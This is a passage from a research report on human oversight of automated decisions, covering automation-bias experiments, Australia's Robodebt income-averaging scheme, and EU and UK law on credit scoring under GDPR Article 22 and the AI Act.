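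Without AI, neither clinicians nor lay people called the police significantly more often for African-American or Muslim men. Both groups did when the AI gave biased recommendations, and clinical experience did not significantly reduce this effect. The disparity disappeared when the AI gave biased flags instead.

This table alone doesn't prove that the wording caused the difference. The clinicians' intervals for African-American men overlap widely, and an effect of the same size can be significant in one group and not in another. Better evidence comes from a second analysis, which measured how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that a participant did so.

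| | Unbiased recommendation | Biased recommendation | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) |
| Lay people | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

The intervals for biased recommendations and biased flags don't overlap for either clinicians or lay people. Participants followed the biased model's recommendations but not its risk flags.

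The clinicians did follow the unbiased model's flags, with an odds ratio of 1.57, so they weren't ignoring all flags. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model favoured the police so often that clinicians found its flags unreasonable. This is a guess, and the intervals for the two kinds of flag overlap between 1.04 and 1.33, so the clinicians may not have treated them very differently. Lay people didn't detectably follow either model's flags, so presenting the advice as a flag seems to have removed both models' influence on them.

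### What the call summaries can't show

The experiment measured disparities and adherence but didn't score decisions as right or wrong. It therefore shows that flags passed on less of this model's bias, but not that they lead to better decisions. Flags that everyone ignored would have done equally well on that measure.

The summaries also stated race and religion openly, for example that a man didn't drink because he was a practising Muslim. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, an accent or a photograph might have brought out biases that the baseline group didn't show. Participants in the flag groups saw nothing when the model favoured medical help, so the flag differed from the recommendation in more than wording.

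Participants made eight decisions online about written cases, with no real caller waiting. A dispatcher who sees flags every day may come to treat each one as an order to send the police, especially if her employer asks her to justify every flag she ignores, but this experiment can't show whether that happens.

The model's age probably matters less. Participants saw a fixed sentence, so GPT-2's weak writing couldn't affect them. A current model could write a persuasive argument for calling the police in a particular case, and the experiment did not test how people would respond to that.

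Other experiments suggest that avoiding the word "should" isn't enough. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked psychology students to classify 60 images of tissue as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on which of two colours covered more of the image. Half the students saw a label, "positive" or "negative", from a fictitious AI. The label was always wrong for ten of the images, and the students could have seen this by looking. Those with the labels misclassified 2.21 of the ten on average, compared with 0.69 for those without. In a second experiment, people who had worked with the labels kept making the same error after the labels were removed.

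A label like "positive" is grammatically a description, but it worked like a recommendation, probably because it fully answered the question the students were given. A flag for violence left at least some of the judgement to the dispatcher.

Rewording a recommendation may have little effect if it is still a recommendation. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which job seekers received the same suggestion as direct advice, as something that similar job seekers had done, or with a note about common biases. The three versions had broadly similar effects.

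### Information with and without a recommendation

Evidence from emergency medicine is less favourable to leaving the recommendation out. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested two displays for teams treating badly injured children. One summarised the child's injuries and vital signs as the information came in and highlighted abnormal values. The other also gave risk predictions and a recommendation on whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery.

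Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and other providers from six US health systems worked through 12 cases, based on real patients for whom at least one of these decisions was a close call. In each case, a voice read out the ambulance report and examination findings for about 90 seconds, and participants had until 30 seconds after it finished to decide. Each person had three cases without AI, three with the summary and six with the summary and recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy, and gave each person 12 recommendations, 3 of which were deliberately wrong.

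The main results, again as odds ratios for a correct decision, were:

- summary and recommendation compared with no AI: 1.80 (1.21–2.70)
- summary alone compared with no AI: 1.26 (0.79–1.98)
- summary and recommendation compared with summary alone: 1.44 (0.96–2.14)

Only the first is statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports giving clinicians the full display over giving them nothing, but it doesn't show that the recommendation was the part that helped.

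The timing of the recommendations makes this more doubtful. They appeared only when the voice finished, and in 134 of 408 decisions the participant had already moved on to the next case. Participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 15 times after a correct recommendation, and from right to wrong twice after an incorrect one. Answers participants settled while the voice was still speaking were right 64% of the time in the recommendation condition and 55% with the summary alone, even though the displays were identical until then. People who later switched don't account for all of that gap, so some of the apparent benefit of recommendations may be chance.

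Participants ranked both displays as more effective than no AI. Eighteen took the recommendations into account and 12 ignored them. Some liked having a check on their own decision, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance or didn't trust a system whose training nobody had explained. Several worried that they could lose their colleagues' trust or face legal action if they overruled the AI, and one surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting it in a real emergency.

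### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations helped participants follow correct advice, but there was no sign that they helped them reject wrong advice. The share of correct advice that participants followed rose from 69.9% without explanations to 74.6% with them. Participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. In the formula for when to ask a reviewer, r (the share of good proposals she refuses) fell from about 30% to 25%, while her catch rate d stayed roughly the same. The explanations may simply have made all the advice a little more convincing.

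In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in three stages, first without help, then with the AI's answer, and then with an explanation as well.

| | Correct answers | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
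| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| With the explanation as well | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer improved accuracy, but the explanation only raised confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a similar result from Steyvers and colleagues. In their study of 301 participants, longer explanations raised people's confidence in a language model's answers but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

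Explanations don't always raise confidence, however. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they made no difference to confidence, which averaged between 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7 in all three groups. Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) liked the explanations and looked at them, but didn't accept significantly more advice or feel significantly more confident. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose pension portfolios, and a written rationale had no detectable effect on how closely they followed the recommendation.

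The clearest exception comes from another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, in which 80 students answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI's answers were right 60% of the time. Students who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, less than if they had copied it every time. Those who also saw the AI's explanation got 72.5% right. They followed the AI more often when it was right (89.2% against 62.5%) and found the right answer themselves more often when it was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%).

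One likely reason is that students can check an explanation of a verbal argument against the text, but must first translate an explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. Consistent with this, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. But Cohen and colleagues used different models and kinds of explanation for the two tasks, and had only 20 students per condition in the LSAT experiment, so they can't isolate the cause. Even with the best explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

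### The case for withholding recommendations

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that explanations fail because they accompany a recommendation. He compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller surveyed an audience of more than 100, only three people preferred Bluster, but most decision software works like Bluster.

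His alternative, **evaluative AI**, gives evidence for and against each option and need not recommend any of them. In his example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The software narrows these to three, and the doctor picks one to examine. For one type of skin cancer, the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding count in favour, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against. She can then look at the other two the same way.

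Miller argues that a single recommendation makes people fixate on one possibility, which contributes to automation bias. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best trainees reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that only gives reasons for its own answer doesn't help people find that evidence.

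Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put the idea to a test with 302 lay people, who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. To measure how far a feature x supports a hypothesis h, they used its weight of evidence:

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Suppose 60% of low-priced houses are old, compared with 30% of other houses. Being old then has a weight of log 2 in favour of a low price. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and zero means the feature makes no difference.

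Each participant judged 12 houses, and the model's prediction was wrong for six of them. One group saw the prediction and the evidence behind it. A second group saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for all three prices.

| | Agreed with a wrong prediction | Disagreed with a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction only | 54.2% | 41.3% |
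| Evidence for all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Showing participants the evidence for every price reduced their agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points and raised their disagreement with correct ones by about 7. They took no more time, and the probabilities they stated were slightly more accurate. But this didn't protect them from misleading evidence. For one house, the evidence pointed to a medium price and every participant chose that price, but the house had sold for a high price.

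### The case against withholding them

Showing evidence instead of the prediction looks better in those figures partly because the model was wrong half the time. If both kinds of error are equally bad and the percentages stay the same, hiding the prediction is worthwhile only when the model is wrong in more than 7 ÷ (21 + 7), or about a quarter, of cases. The threshold may be higher, since someone who rejects a wrong price can still pick another wrong one. People would presumably also treat a more reliable model differently. A tool that is right 95% of the time would probably do more good by giving its answer, unless its mistakes are much more harmful than its correct answers are helpful.

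Flags had the same drawback in the emergency-call experiment, where both clinicians and lay people followed the unbiased model's recommendations more closely than its flags. People who word outputs as flags to limit the harm from a bad model should expect users to benefit less when the model is good.

Weighing evidence also takes effort. Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, made by an accountable person with time to explore the options. He accepts that people may like it less than a simple answer, and that those who ignore recommendations might ignore evidence too. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 21 people tried both approaches on an investment task. The AI that commented on the user's own reasoning led to slightly better outcomes, while the one that made recommendations took less effort to use and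 offered more new ideas. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred.

People can also read evidence as a recommendation. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, built several displays for doctors treating sepsis and tried them with 25 physicians. One display showed how often clinicians had chosen each treatment for similar patients. It made no recommendation, but the researchers note that a doctor could read the most common treatment as one. The legal line between software that recommends and software that directs raises a similar problem. The study examined how doctors reasoned and didn't test whether their decisions were correct.

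In an emergency, the timing of a recommendation may matter as much as whether one is given. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that later recommendations are more likely to be right, because they are based on more information, but less likely to change what the team does. Their display in effect let clinicians form their own view before showing a recommendation that could challenge it, which should limit automation bias. But in a third of the decisions, the recommendation came too late for the clinician to see it.

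## Robodebt: an income comparison treated as a debt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits through Centrelink, ran a scheme that Australians nicknamed Robodebt. A mismatch between a person's tax and welfare records could lead to a demand for money without an official looking at the case. In the emergency-call experiment, by contrast, each flag went to a person who could ignore it.

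The software followed fixed rules written by people and learned nothing from data. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) contrasts such programs with machine learning, which tends to be less predictable. The case still bears on AI because it concerns what an agency may do based on an output, which doesn't depend on how the software produced it. Even with simple rules, the scheme was hard to understand from outside. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* notes that it took Senate hearings, court cases and a royal commission to work out the details, and that the reasoning of a true AI system might be impossible to reconstruct.

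### From a mismatch to a demand

The Federal Court of Australia, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), set out how the system worked:

1. The software took the income that employers had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period under review. This is **income averaging**.
2. It compared the result with the income the person had reported to Centrelink each fortnight.
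3. If the comparison indicated an overpayment, it sent her a letter asking her to confirm or update her income by a deadline.
4. If she didn't reply, or her evidence didn't explain the difference, the software assumed that the averaged figures were correct, calculated a debt and sent her a notice of it.
5. If she didn't pay, the government could take the money from her tax refund or bank account.

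The tax record is a descriptive output because it reports how much an employer paid a person. The averaged figure is a predictive output, as this report uses the term, because it estimates her income in one past fortnight, which the tax record doesn't show. The debt notice is a command. Unless she sent in evidence, the agency learned nothing new about her income between obtaining the tax record and issuing the notice.

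The process resembles level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, except that the person who had to stop the computer in time was the supposed debtor, who might not have known the process was under way.

### The averaging error

A person's benefit entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, so that they got help when they had little or no work. An annual total can't establish how much they earned in a particular fortnight.

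Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. She claims benefit only while she is out of work and correctly reports that she has no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

To illustrate the debt this could produce, suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

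| | Actual income | Averaged income | Benefit paid | Benefit due on averaged income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fortnight in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None claimed | None claimed |
| Each fortnight out of work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$500 | A$50 |

The software would calculate an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing. With the 10% penalty that the department added to debts, the bill would be A$6,435.

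Another woman might earn A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claim benefit in half of them and hide her earnings. Her tax record would also show A$26,000, but she would actually have been overpaid A$5,850. The two women's records are identical, so no calculation on them can tell the women apart. The mismatch is a good reason to ask each of them when she earned the money, but it doesn't justify raising a debt against either.

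Averaging over the exact dates of employment would have cleared the first woman, but employers didn't have to give a more precise period than the financial year. Exact dates wouldn't have helped people whose hours changed from week to week. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the royal commission adds that students were particularly exposed, because the tax and academic years don't coincide.

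### What officials used to check

The department had compared tax and welfare records for years before Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, described how the process changed. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

| | Before | Under Robodebt |
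|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 20,000 files a year, chosen for large mismatches and a high likelihood of overpayment | 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years in the original plan |
| Role of tax data | A reason to review the file | Enough to raise a debt if the person supplied no accepted alternative |
| Who gathered evidence | An official, who checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required details from her employers | The recipient |
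| Averaging | In limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that it matched her real income | Automatic in the absence of accepted evidence |
| How far back | Reviews every year | About five years |

LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reported that the department was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week by the end of 2016. It had previously reviewed about that many files a year.

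A mismatch in the extra cases was also probably less likely to mean a real debt than one in the earlier cases, since the Royal Commission thought that earlier reviews had already found most of the overpaid money for those years. Yet this was when the department stopped checking.

The burden of proof also moved from officials to recipients, who had to show that they didn't owe the debt, often with payslips up to five years old. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the department had the power to demand these documents itself.

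The letters also made it difficult to contest a debt. The staff who designed them deliberately left out the compliance division's phone number to make people respond online. The debt notices told people they could ask for a review, but the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) points out that the letters didn't explain the basis of the debts. Recipients who didn't know that the department had averaged their income could hardly object to it.

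The scheme relied heavily on treating a failure to reply as evidence of a debt. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Not replying is evidence of a debt only if people who owe money are less likely to reply than people who don't. The department wrote to the addresses it had on file, sometimes years after a person had stopped claiming, and people who never see a letter don't answer it, whether or not they owe money.

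People who replied could also end up with a debt. Some logged on and confirmed the annual figure because it was correct. The system then averaged that figure across fortnights and raised a debt, without warning them beforehand. Confirming their annual income did not establish what they had earned in each fortnight or that they owed money.

### Legal advice, courts and settlements

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. Cabinet approved the scheme, and the law did not change.

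By the end of May 2017, a tribunal that reviewed government decisions had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 cases. The government kept using averaging and didn't take the question to a court. It didn't concede until November 2019, when it agreed in a test case brought by a woman named Amato that her debt was invalid because the decision-maker didn't have the information needed to establish it. That month the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income, and in 2020 it began refunding the money.

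The Federal Court put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives the Royal Commission's count as 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, with A$1.751 billion to repay or cancel, which is a similar sum but many more people. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, the Royal Commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and linked it to at least three known suicides.

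A class action ended in a A$112 million settlement in 2021, on top of the refunds. The judge who approved it thought officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, and two members of the class action tried to reopen the case. They wanted to claim misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and that they knew of or disregarded the risk of harm.

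The government settled again, and in June 2026 the Federal Court of Australia replaced the 2021 orders and approved payments of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). Most eligible people can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment of their losses. Because the case settled, no trial decided whether officials had committed misfeasance, though the judge considered the claim stronger for the period from 2017.

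SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Much of that is refunds and cancelled debts. The budget package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### The missing human and the invalid inference

One explanation for Robodebt's failure is that it had no human in the loop. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, considered this "basically the key message" of the Royal Commission's report. The explanation has some merit, because under the old process an official would have contacted the first woman in the example or her employer, found out when she lost her job, and closed the file.

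But staff also raised these debts manually. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists a "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" among the scheme's versions (PAYG is the income data that employers send to the tax office). In this 2015 version, staff did much of what the software did later, but they still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if nobody replied.

In 2021, the Federal Court declared that a debt decision was invalid if the government had relied only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person earned a steady income. Averaging can be reasonable with such evidence, as when a recipient agrees that she earned the same amount every fortnight. The declarations contain no exception for averages that an official has approved, so a debt's validity didn't depend on whether the process was automated.

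Neither settlement compensates people whose debts were calculated from payslips or bank statements they sent in response to an automated letter. The judge in 2021 thought their claims would probably fail, because the debts were based on accurate income information.

The second diagnosis, that the inference was invalid no matter who applied it, therefore explains more of the case. It applies even to people who had been overpaid. The government argued in court that some people did owe money and that it could keep what it had collected from them, but it accepted that averaging hadn't established those debts.

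Removing officials still made the harm much worse, because they had collected the evidence that was now missing. An official put back at the end of the process, with an averaged figure and an "approve" button, would have caught almost none of the errors that mattered, like the warehouse buyer with the wrong stock count. She would have limited the damage by slowing the scheme down, but each debt she approved on that figure alone would have been just as invalid.

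Cabinet had approved the scheme itself, based on a proposal that left out the rule's main defect. The department then applied the rule to hundreds of thousands of cases under that single approval. Robodebt needed a check on the rule as well as a separate check on each debt.

### Reform of automated decisions

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It said people affected by an automated decision should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain the process in plain language, and outside experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* compared the government's plans with the European Union's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated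 processing.

Carney tests the reforms made by 2026 against an imaginary new scheme with a similar flaw. He asks how people would discover the automation, how they could get a decision reviewed, whether one successful review would lead to a wider correction, and whether exposing a fault would ensure that the government fixed it. He concludes that people again have adequate ways to correct decisions about themselves, but that the reforms neglect harm across a whole system. He suggests new regulators and more active oversight. Robodebt's history supports his concern, since about 29 tribunal decisions against averaging didn't stop the department from using it on other people.

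Any new law also has to define an automated decision. Carney uses the term only for systems that effectively replace a human decision, not for those that assist one. In the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee uses a broader definition that includes software that recommends a decision or automates part of the fact-finding. The broader definition seems safer, because an official who turns an averaged figure into a debt has, at least formally, made the decision herself, and a law limited to full automation might not cover the same error.

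Critics called the automated assessments of people's needs at the government's disability insurance agency "Roboplanning". According to iTnews, the minister, Bill Shorten, rejected the comparison with Robodebt because the agency kept a human in the loop and staff could change people's plans. That is a real difference, but how much it protects people depends on whether staff have evidence about the person beyond the assessment and time to use it.

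## SCHUFA: a credit score that counts as the decision

Since 2018, the European Union has had a law that covers only fully automated decisions. Such a law is easy to avoid if one organisation's software produces a number and another organisation formally decides. In 2023, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), ruled on whether the law could cover a credit score.

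### A refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells lenders information about people's creditworthiness. Its scores are predictive outputs. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) in case C-634/21 explains that SCHUFA places a person in a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as others in that group did.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but refused to disclose which factors went into the score or how much each one counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

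OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

Her score was 85.96%, according to Nathan Genicot's analysis of the ruling, *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). If we read this as the probability that she would repay, there was about a one in seven chance that she wouldn't. Suppose a bank earns €1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses €5,000 on one that isn't. Lending to her is then worth 0.8596 × €1,000 − 0.1404 × €5,000, or about €158 on average. If the bank instead loses €8,000 on a failed loan, lending to her loses about €264 on average. SCHUFA's score is the same in both cases, so the bank also needs its own figures to justify a refusal.

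This supports SCHUFA's defence, since only the bank can decide how much risk is acceptable. But a bank usually makes that choice once, by setting a cut-off. If it refuses everyone who scores below 90%, it has nothing left to decide when it receives OQ's score.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The law in question is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision if three conditions hold:

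- There is a **decision**, which the regulation doesn't define.
- The decision rests **solely on automated processing**. This includes profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict her reliability or economic situation.
- The decision has a **legal effect** on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The regulation's introduction gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

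Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. A company may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

Each exception comes with safeguards. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A national law that authorises automated decisions must provide similar protection. According to the CJEU, this protection must include sound statistical methods, measures to correct inaccurate data and measures to prevent discrimination. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

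People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences they can expect. OQ cared most about this right because she wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at her score.

Under these safeguards, a human reviews the decision only after it is made, and only if the person affected asks. A lender that relies on the contract exception could refuse 1,000 applicants automatically and have an employee reconsider the 20 who complain. This is a weaker safeguard than having a human in the loop for every refusal, but it costs much less and directs the employee's attention to people who have something to say about their case. As Robodebt showed, people who don't know they can object, or can't face objecting, are left with the automated decision.

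### Why the Court treated the score as the decision

The CJEU found that SCHUFA's scoring met all three conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. As for the effect on the applicant, the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore played a determining role, and the Court concluded that producing it was itself a decision.

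The Court also considered what would happen if the score were only a preparatory step. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score's logic, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might have made one, but it generally couldn't explain the score because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it. The applicant could then be left without an explanation from either company. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and a way of circumventing Article 22.

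The Court asked whether SCHUFA's calculation was fully automated, but not whether the bank's handling of the application was. On this reading, a score still counts as the decision under Article 22 if the bank's refusals follow it in almost all cases, even if an employee signs each one.

Credit scoring can still be legal after the ruling, but SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court thought that only a provision of German data protection law could supply it. That court had serious doubts about the provision, partly because it regulates the use of a score but not its creation. The CJEU left it to the German court to check whether the provision qualified. If it didn't, SCHUFA would have been scoring people without a legal basis.

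### Whether a forecaster should answer for how others use a forecast

One objection is that SCHUFA is now answerable for what its customers do. Suppose one bank refuses everyone with a score below 90%, while another weighs the score alongside income and savings and lends to half of those people. OQ's score would be a decision if SCHUFA sent it to the first bank but probably not if it sent it to the second, even though SCHUFA did the same work for both.

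Verfassungsblog points out that this is hard to apply. Some of the GDPR's duties to inform people take effect before the company processes their data, so SCHUFA would need to know in advance how a customer will use the score. Landlords, employers and insurers may also use credit scores, and may use them differently. The Court's test is also vague because "almost all cases" is not a percentage. A bank that approved one low-scoring applicant in ten could argue that it falls outside the test.

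The general objection has good replies. Unlike a weather service, SCHUFA uses a named person's data to produce a forecast about her, and sells it to companies that are deciding whether to do business with her. It can ask those companies how they use its scores and limit that use by contract. It is also the only party that can explain a score or correct the calculation behind it.

The ruling makes SCHUFA responsible for the score but not for everything the bank does, and the bank still chooses the cut-off. This leaves a practical difficulty, because someone at SCHUFA can remove a false entry from OQ's file but can't grant her the loan. If she objects that she starts a better-paid job next month, only the bank can act on that. The CJEU didn't settle whether the bank's refusal can be a second automated decision with its own safeguards, but it would have to be one for the protection to work in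 such a case.

One way to remove the uncertainty would be to treat every credit agency score as a decision, however the agency's customer uses it. Verfassungsblog mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as a possible model. The Act requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee and describe the key factors that lowered them. This rule is easier to apply to all scores because it only requires disclosure. Article 22 prohibits a score that counts as a decision unless an exception applies, so treating every score as a decision would also restrict lenders who use scores with care.

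### What counts as human involvement

A bank that wants its own decisions to fall outside Article 22 has to involve a person in them. The GDPR doesn't define how much involvement is enough, but the European data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) require more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

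For a loan officer, this comes down to three things:

- **Authority.** She can approve a loan despite a low score. If a manager has to countersign every approval of this kind but no refusals, her authority is weaker than it looks.
- **Information.** She sees evidence other than the score, such as payslips and account history. With the score alone, she can only repeat it.
- **Real power to change the result.** She has time to examine the case, and her employer doesn't punish her for disagreeing with the software. An officer who handles 200 applications in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

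In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their review was more than symbolic.

How often a reviewer overrules the software is useful but ambiguous evidence. An officer who follows the score 99% of the time may be rubber-stamping, or the score may be very good. A bank can only tell the difference by checking what she does when the score is wrong.

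In the United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing that involvement must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. Ministers can make regulations on what does and doesn't count as meaningful.

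The test looks demanding, and a bank that almost always follows a credit score would probably struggle to pass it. But the same Act made it easier to take fully automated decisions. The general prohibition now applies only to significant decisions that use sensitive data. A company can automate most other significant decisions if it informs the person, lets her make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention if she wants it. So a British lender that fails the test usually has to offer these safeguards, while an EU lender would also need one of the three exceptions. The Act also leaves open whether a score that one company sells to another can itself be "the decision". British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling, but it doesn't bind them.

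### The explanation owed to the applicant

The SCHUFA ruling gave people like OQ a right to meaningful information but didn't specify what the company has to tell them. The CJEU specified this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

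The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result, so a general description of how credit scoring works is not enough. Handing over a complex algorithm or a detailed account of every step would also be inadequate, because most people wouldn't understand either. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result.

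For OQ, such an explanation might read, "Your score is 85.96%. Without the three missed phone payments in 2017, it would be 93%." If she never had a contract with that phone company, she would know which entry to challenge. She would have to get the cut-off from the bank, but if it was 90%, she would also know that the bank refused her the loan because of the error.

The experiments described earlier gave little reason to think that explanations generally help reviewers reject bad advice. An applicant is better placed than most of those participants because she knows facts about herself that the software may have got wrong, and she can use the explanation to decide which ones to check. It helps her less if the data are correct and the model is at fault, because she can learn that missed payments lower the score without learning whether they lower it by the right amount. It is also not reliable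 advice on what to do next. Closing a credit card might raise her score without making her more likely to repay, because a predictor of repayment need not be a cause of it.

Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, had relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much she gets to see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

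### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act deals with human involvement earlier, when a developer designs the system. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those that detect financial fraud. A system in a high-risk area can be exempt from the strict rules if it only does preparatory work for a human assessment, which is a version of SCHUFA's defence, but this exemption isn't available to systems that profile people.

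Under Article 14, a developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
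- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

Most of this concerns what overseers *can* do. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each credit score or refusal, so human-on-the-loop arrangements are possible. It is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. This makes human approval a required step between a descriptive output ("this is the same person") and the action.

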